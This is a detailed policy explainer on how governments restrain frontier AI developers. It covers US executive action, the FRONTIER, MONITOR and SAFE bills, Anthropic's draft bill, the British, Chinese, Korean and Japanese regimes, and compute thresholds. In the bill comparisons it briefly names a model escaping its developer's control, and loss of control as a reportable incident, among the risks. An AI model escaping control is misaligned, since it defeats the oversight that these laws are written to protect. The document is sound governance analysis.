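| A power to refuse, restrict or suspend | In practice, yes. Its legal basis is disputed |
| Penalties for going ahead without permission | Only for breaking a formal order, such as the export-control letter |
| Stated reasons and a right of appeal | No for informal requests. Companies can sue over a formal order |

In practice, the government can restrain AI companies as a licensing system would, but its officials face hardly any of the limits that such a system would place on them. Unlike a drug company that is denied approval, OpenAI in June did not know which standard it had missed and could not contest the decision.

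"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, which reached the general public only after officials agreed, but there is not enough evidence to describe the whole system that way. The known cases are two interventions in the same month, both prompted by the models' hacking ability, against companies that run their models on their own servers and do business with the government. A better test would come if a leading developer released a covered model without offering it to the government first. If officials did nothing, the officially voluntary framework would also be voluntary in practice.

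### Fast discretion against published criteria

The advantage of executive discretion is that it's fast. Lutnick's letter took effect the evening it arrived, whereas a new regulation usually needs months of consultation and a statute can take years. Officials can also respond to dangers nobody foresaw when the rules were written, such as a new jailbreak. There is also good reason for some of the secrecy. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the government was looking for.

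Even people who objected to the June directive accept that the government needs some power of this kind. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

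Clayton makes a different argument about speed, that the United States is safer if it develops AI before its adversaries do. This argument is a reason to keep any review short, and it counts against the June directive as much as for it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

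The most serious objection to unpublished criteria is that they invite abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on what its models may output. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or they could delay a company's model while a competitor with ties to the president's family releases its own. If the rules are secret, the public might never find out about such abuses.

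Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government is strict enough. A classified threshold might be so high that it misses dangerous models, and outside experts could not point this out. Developers cannot design a model or plan a launch around a standard they have not seen. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the result a "shadow AI policy", made without clear rules, through interventions in individual companies.

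The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, objects to export controls as a tool, arguing that they work only where officials can track physical goods. As with an EU recall, this is true of downloadable weights, but Anthropic cut off access to both of its hosted models within hours. The difficulty in June was that it could not cut off only foreigners.

The government could address most of these objections without giving up its power to act quickly or revealing its tests. It could keep the test questions classified and still publish who decides, how long a decision may take, which kinds of capability count, and how a company can appeal. Mayer Brown describes one way to do part of this under existing law. Once officials have settled on technical criteria, they could list models that meet them in a temporary export-control category meant for newly identified technologies, so every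 developer would know in advance which models concerned the government.

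## What would the bills before Congress change?

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so US developers answer to a few states and to an executive branch that acts largely at its own discretion. Three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would give federal oversight a clearer legal basis. Each would have a Commerce Department regulator oversee testing and would let the government block a dangerous model. The bills differ on whether a developer should need permission for every release. All three would leave stricter state laws in place, whereas the main federal effort in 2025 was to stop states from regulating AI.

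### Attempts to displace state laws

*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law. A valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. A federal *floor* lets states demand more than the federal rule, while a *ceiling* does not. For example, if Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and made that a floor, California could still require reports within 24.

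In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. It would have put no federal duties on frontier developers in exchange. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from the bill.

President Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress in December 2025. His executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered burdensome. But a president cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a judge that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute, and there was no federal statute on frontier AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law that would displace the state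 ones.

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of June 2026, would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated the use of AI. California, for example, would have lost its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, but it could have restricted how a hospital used a finished model. The draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support such a law, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to do so.

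In return, large developers would have faced reporting duties and mandatory outside audits, as Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) explain in *US Federal*, a law firm's summary. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft.

Supporters of preemption usually argue that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports supporters' view that one national standard would help innovation. For frontier developers this argument is weak so far, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical. It will become stronger if state laws diverge, for instance if California adopts the "kill switches" that its governor asked agencies to study.

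### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into tiers, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out:

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Model reports and incident reports |
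| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the law to a dangerous model that a developer had trained with less compute by using a more efficient method.

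The annual audit checks whether a large developer follows its own framework. The licensed private verifier, called an independent verification organisation, has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough. The bill defines them as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That definition sets no limit on the risk itself, so a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a substantial chance of disaster.

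Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier would report at least every six months and could see unredacted records. It could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But nobody could sue the verifier over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

The bill also defines a safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. A developer would have to report any loss of control or any theft of model weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

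A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day that the violation continued. A developer that went a month without a required audit could owe $30 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Breaking an emergency order to suspend a model could cost $10 million a day.

The main objection in July was to the bill's preemption of state law. The bill would have barred state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and its sponsors named SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. Suppose Larkfield, the invented San Francisco company with $650 million in 2025 revenue, had spent $800 million on AI development over three years. California requires it to have a safety framework. Under the July bill, it would have been too small for the federal framework requirement, and California could no longer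 have required a framework either.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed this clause and complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases called the bill a step in the right direction but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready.

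The replacements might have taken a while. The regulator would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a new office could hardly meet that deadline, because the Commerce Department would first have to find an Under Secretary and hire staff. Very large developers would then have up to a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first suitable one was licensed.

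Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version no longer preempts stronger state laws, still relies on independent verifiers, and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

### MONITOR and SAFE

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had argued for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. His bill goes further and would create a licensing system in which an independent verification organisation assesses each advanced model and the developer needs the regulator's approval to release it. Hashim and colleagues compare this to a formal version of the Trump administration's current practice. They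 do not give a compute threshold or scale of fines for the bill.

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Under the draft, government staff would work inside AI companies and test frontier models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

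Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed others. Hugging Face, for instance, might be able to sue OpenAI over the July intrusion without relying only on existing law. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises civil penalties and describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

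SAFE is the first of these bills to address the speed of progress directly. Under the bill, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, could make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

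Most of SAFE would not take effect until 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, time horizons would grow about 32-fold in 18 months. The standards would therefore first apply to models far more capable than those the sponsors had in mind.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would need to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. AI companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to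 come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Safety advocates attacked the draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He also feared that a weak law would prevent a stronger one from passing.

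Anthropic replied that the bill contained "sensible policies" from a framework it had been promoting openly since June. The draft would have overridden some state laws. The company conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

The critics are right that the draft is weaker than FRONTIER, mainly because a judge would have to agree before the government could act. It is less clear whether the draft is weaker than current law, since the Commerce Department's authority for its June directive against Anthropic was doubtful. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, having lost two products on 90 minutes' notice. But in June its chief executive had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside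 assessors found its risks unacceptable. The draft would give the government less power than he wanted, because a risk can be unacceptable long before it is imminent.

### One dangerous model under four bills

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside companies | Registered private evaluators |
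| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary | Regulator, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary | A court, at the government's request |
| Ground for blocking it | Imminent catastrophic risk | No approval | Unacceptable danger | Imminent risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion |
| Stricter state laws | Survive under the revised version | Survive | Survive | Some displaced |

Suppose Larkfield has grown. Over three years it has earned $6 billion and spent $11 billion on AI development, which makes it a very large developer under FRONTIER. A week before it plans to release a model, tests show that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that controls power stations, which no public model can do.

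Under FRONTIER, as written in July, Larkfield first decides whether to release the model, and must hold it back if its own framework requires that. If its verifier concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary can also act without a referral. A provisional order takes effect as soon as Larkfield receives it, so the government could stop the release within days. That order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.

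Larkfield would have rights that Anthropic lacked in June. The order would have to give reasons and state the conditions for lifting it. The company could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.

Much would depend on whether the catastrophic risk was "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". The Secretary could argue that the risk is impending once Larkfield has set a release date. Larkfield could answer that nobody is known to be planning an attack. If the verifier agreed that the risk was not imminent but no longer considered Larkfield's safeguards adequate, the verifier would have to report this within seven days. Larkfield would then have 21 days to send the regulator its response, and could release the model in the meantime unless its framework forbade it.

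Under MONITOR, Larkfield could not release the model until the regulator approved it. Officials would not have to prove an emergency to block the release, and any delay would cost Larkfield sales instead of exposing the public to the model.

Under SAFE, government testers would probably have found the capability before Larkfield's staff began using the model in their own work. The Secretary could then have blocked the model as unacceptably dangerous. But the testers might not be in place during the law's first 18 months, in which case the Secretary would have to rely on the emergency power and on whatever Larkfield or others disclosed.

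Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which would then need to convince a judge to issue an order. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, but Larkfield could release the model before the judge ruled. If Larkfield had already published the weights, the order would come too late.

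### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, counts 256 House seats for Democrats to 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44. It reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on worries about AI. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January.

None of the three bills is likely to become law before this Congress ends. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the July FRONTIER bill to two committees the day it was introduced and lists no action since. Bills that haven't passed when a Congress ends lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them in 2027.

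Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair if Democrats won the Senate. In October she set out six principles for AI legislation, including a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Under her, the committee could therefore favour government testing, as in SAFE, over relying mainly on private verifiers.

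A Democratic majority can pass a bill in the House without Republican help. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least five Republicans would have to agree. President Trump could also veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which by WilmerHale's count means 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate if everyone votes.

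Preemption is the concession most likely to win Republican votes, since Obernolte and the White House both wanted it, but it is also what many safety advocates most opposed. The three December bills omit it, and only SAFE has a Republican sponsor. Maloy, who backs SAFE, praised it for leaving Utah room to set its own safeguards, which suggests that not every Republican considers preemption essential.

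## What do Britain, China and other governments require?

Governments outside the United States and the EU require less of frontier developers, or require different things. Britain has a well-regarded testing institute but no law requiring developers to work with it. China makes companies register chatbots before the public can use them, and checks the chatbots mainly for forbidden content. South Korea's law sets safety duties for the largest models, but its fines are small and the government has promised not to impose them before 2027. Japan's law has no fines. None of these governments can recall a model that a foreign developer has published for anyone to download.

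### Voluntary testing in Britain

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. It tests models before and after release, by agreement with their developers, and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, as the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later it had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* that two OpenAI tools have since broken AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

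AISI is not a regulator, and companies can refuse its tests. Suppose Larkfield, the invented San Francisco company, let AISI test a model, and AISI found that the model could take over hospital networks. AISI could warn Larkfield and ministers, but Larkfield could still release the model in Britain the next day.

Early access depends on the US government as well as the companies. In October 2026 Narayan said that the British government had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to keep that access. The Trump administration's secret framework for examining new models may limit what American developers can show to allies.

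### Two committees ask for a law

On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has twelve members from both Houses, called for an AI bill. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals mostly with harms such as sexualised deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places, and much less with catastrophic risk. The committee wanted a single AI regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and prior approval for other high-risk systems. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) also points out that existing regulators cannot test a system before release or block one that poses unacceptable risks. The government missed the deadline for a reply and made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

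Two months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee looked more closely at frontier models. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI but argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access, incident disclosure, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps in British rules. California already has laws on two of them, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The EU has filled two more by giving its regulator the right to access models and the power to take them off the market.

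### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected mandatory testing on 6 December. He told the BBC that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried. Constantin reports that officials also worry that companies might stop giving AISI early access to their models if Britain created a new regulator.

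The objection has some merit. Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own, and its market is smaller than the EU's, so a company would lose less by staying away. There is also some evidence that companies hold models back. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU.

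Those figures support Reynolds less than they seem to. Britain had no frontier law, so frontier rules cannot explain its 7 percent rate. The EU had the strictest such rules of any Western government, and its rate was only four percentage points higher. A tougher British law might cause a few more delays, but the figures give little reason to expect a general withdrawal.

Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing a law of its own. The US export-control directive of June left British customers without two Anthropic models. In July, the Commons science committee said this showed that even allies could cut Britain off, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

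Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU already does this, and most of the large American developers have signed its code of practice. The fear about AISI is harder to dismiss, since a company that shows an adviser its weaknesses may be less open with a body that can punish it. Parliament could reduce that risk by keeping AISI as a tester and giving enforcement to another body, though companies would expect the two to share information.

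Ministers have sought narrower powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and health. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in September ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. In October Narayan said they were also looking at how to identify and report near misses, which the US state laws mostly leave out.

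The UK government tabled a clause on AI on 19 October. Its stated purpose is to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed regulations and consultation are to follow. Smith reads the clause more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions if they refuse. On that reading, a developer could come under the law because a British energy company used its model. Both accounts could be right, since a broadly worded power may have little effect until ministers write the regulations. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

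### What China requires before launch

China's main binding rules apply to services offered to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers in mainland China to use lawful training data and prevent content that Chinese law forbids. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. This normally includes general-purpose chatbots. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

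Companies generally have to complete this process before they launch, so it is closer to licensing than anything in the EU or the US state laws. But it tests for different dangers. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, explains what a company should do:

1. Build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of personal rights.
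2. Put at least 1,000 of them to the model and check that at least 90 percent of the answers are acceptable.
3. Test the model on a separate set of questions that it should refuse, and check that it refuses at least 95 percent.

A model could do well on these tests and still be very good at breaking into computer systems, because the tests measure what it will say to the public rather than the most harmful thing it can do. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

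The AI Safety Governance Framework comes much closer to the concerns of Western frontier laws. The same standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The second version covers loss of human control and the use of AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The amendment is binding, but this provision assigns the task to the state and sets no tests or thresholds for developers.

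### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems above a compute threshold, which a government decree sets at 10^26 operations, the same as in the US state laws. The decree adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how serious its effects could be. When the act took effect, officials said that no existing system met all these requirements.

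A company that does meet it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The act also covers conduct abroad that affects South Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

The penalties are very light. If a company neglected its Article 32 duties, the ministry would first order it to correct the problem, and could fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) only if it disobeyed. The maximum fine would be about 0.003 percent of Larkfield's annual revenue. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act may still give officials useful information, but the fine alone would not deter a large developer.

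Japan chose not to include penalties in its 2025 act on promoting AI research and use, which has been fully in force since September 2025. The act tells companies to make an effort to use AI responsibly and to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. The act has no compute threshold and does not require a safety framework or a model report. A company that rejected the government's advice would risk its reputation and its relations with officials, which may matter more in Japan than a small fine.

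| | Britain | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Agreements between AISI and developers | Interim Measures on generative AI | AI Basic Act | 2025 act promoting AI |
| Who is covered | Developers that agree | Providers of services to the public | Systems above 10^26 operations that meet further conditions | AI businesses generally |
| Check before release | Voluntary testing | Security assessment and registration | Developer's own risk assessment | None |
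| Penalty | None | Penalties under other laws, or suspension of the service | Up to 30 million won for defying an order | None |

### Models that anyone can download

All these rules work best when a developer keeps its model on its own servers. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published and therefore no longer controls. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it, or retrain it, which may remove its safeguards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

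Suppose a company in Hangzhou publishes a model's weights, and a week later researchers find that the model can automate attacks on hospitals. The European Commission could order the company to withdraw the model from the EU market, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. California's definition of a frontier developer does not exclude foreign companies, but the Attorney General would struggle to collect a penalty from one with no American assets. China has the most power over the company, but its Interim Measures cover services to the Chinese public, and publishing weights for foreigners is probably not such a service. British regulators would have no power to act against the company.

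The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considers it a growing problem for Britain that most leading AI developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. The Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, and the committee expects these models to spread through the economy because they are cheap and easy to access.

A government that cannot regulate the developers could restrict the users instead, for example by keeping such models out of power stations and hospitals. This could protect a power company from depending on a model with hidden flaws, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model to attack the company.

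Open-weight models therefore have to be tested before publication. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for independent testing of advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release. She compared it to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent annually on AI worldwide, a ratio of about one to 25,000. Her proposal would need support from the governments of the countries where developers are based, above all the United States and China.

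### What international agreements ask of developers

No summit since Seoul has produced that support. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to set risk thresholds and publish safety frameworks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that put no duties on developers. The United States and Britain declined to sign. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading companies voluntarily promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages, but neither promise limits what a company may build or release.

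Constantin reports that King Charles hosted another summit on 4 December 2026, which produced the Dumfries House Principles. Principles agreed at such an event have no legal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is legally binding, but only on the states that ratify it, and they can choose how to apply it to private companies.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to go further through the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists:

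- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third resemble duties in existing laws. The fourth would be very hard to reconcile with publishing a dangerous model's weights, since nobody can control who downloads them. The announcement does not mention open-weight models, and it gives no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

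The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus, and its declarations do not bind companies, so each member would have to pass its own law or pressure its own developers. Britain has kept open the option of introducing protections before the talks finish, Business Quarter reports. The Commons business committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety. A treaty could create firmer obligations than a G20 declaration, but only for governments that chose to join.

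## Can a fixed threshold pick out the right models?

Most frontier AI laws cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Companies and officials can apply this threshold fairly easily, but it is becoming a worse guide to which models are dangerous. Some of the most capable models of 2026 used too little training compute to reach the threshold in the US state laws. The EU has a lower threshold and can also add individual models below it.

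### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted.

Before training starts, a developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it cannot test a model's abilities until the model exists. According to the California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, when the department reviews SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

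Compute has also roughly tracked capability. When Epoch AI estimated the training compute of several models from their benchmark scores alone, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a very large training run from a small one, but not to tell reliably whether a model falls above or below a legal threshold.

### Calculating training compute

For a language model, the standard estimate is:

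C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

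| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above the EU's 10^25 line? | Above the US states' 10^26 line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The 400-billion-parameter example closely resembles Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25.

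The formula covers only the initial training. Reinforcement learning takes extra compute, partly because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem. In the earlier example of Larkfield, the invented San Francisco company, this extra compute took the total past 10^26.

### What the laws count

According to CSIS, the EU's basic duties start at 10^23 training operations, and its duties for models with systemic risk normally start at 10^25. A model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, reaches the lower threshold after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover only models above 10^26, and most of their duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

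SB 53's threshold adds up the compute used for initial training, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) and other material changes. The EU's threshold is also cumulative.

The laws are more lenient when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own, bringing the total above 10^26. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", so the start-up probably has no duties under it. In the EU, companies that fine-tune others' models have only light transparency duties, according to CSIS. The vetoed SB 1047 would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuned models of 10^25 operations and $10 million of compute.

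### How many models are above each line?

Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. At least one more has passed 10^26 since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has the highest estimate in Epoch's database, about 9.4 × 10^26, according to Our World in Data. Far more models exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number at 324 or more in May 2025.

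These counts cover only known models, and the real totals could be much higher. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Developers often keep the number secret, so Epoch has to infer it from what they disclose. One method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. If an analyst assumes half the true number of chips, the compute estimate will also be half the true figure.

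When the hardware is also secret, Epoch may estimate training compute from benchmark scores, which can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the benchmark method gives 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold for models with systemic risk.

An Epoch AI list that runs to mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice as many as CSIS counted a year later. The number of such models cannot have fallen, so the two counts must differ in which estimates they accept. Epoch labels its estimates for only nine of the 33 as high-precision and gives no figure for eight. It could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed 10^25. The list also puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, although CSIS counts it among the three models above 10^26.

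Regulators can demand better information than Epoch has, but they still depend on what companies tell them. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check a developer's compute figure.

In May 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would be above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even its conservative scenario had about ten by 2027. The known total is well below that, partly because of secrecy and partly because some leading developers have needed less compute than the trend implied.

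### Better training methods

In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 operations, and that many had used considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. A reply to the post points out that because the disclosure covers only "most" models, Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Outsiders do not know whether they did, though one earlier guess, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, put Mythos at around 10^27, based only on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power.

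SB 53 requires a model report only for a frontier model. If a Claude model were trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, Anthropic could release it in California without a report. Anthropic does publish such reports, but one for that model would be voluntary. In the EU, the same model would be well above the threshold for systemic risk. A developer that had never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have no duties under SB 53, however capable its models were.

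Compute figures for the largest known training runs also suggest that methods now matter more. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, from 19 months later, is only about twice as high. That is growth of roughly 1.6-fold a year, compared with about 4.3-fold a year for notable models since 2010. Undisclosed runs may have been larger. Capability growth did not slow to match the known runs. METR's time horizon for the best public models rose from about an hour to as much as 27 hours over roughly the same period.

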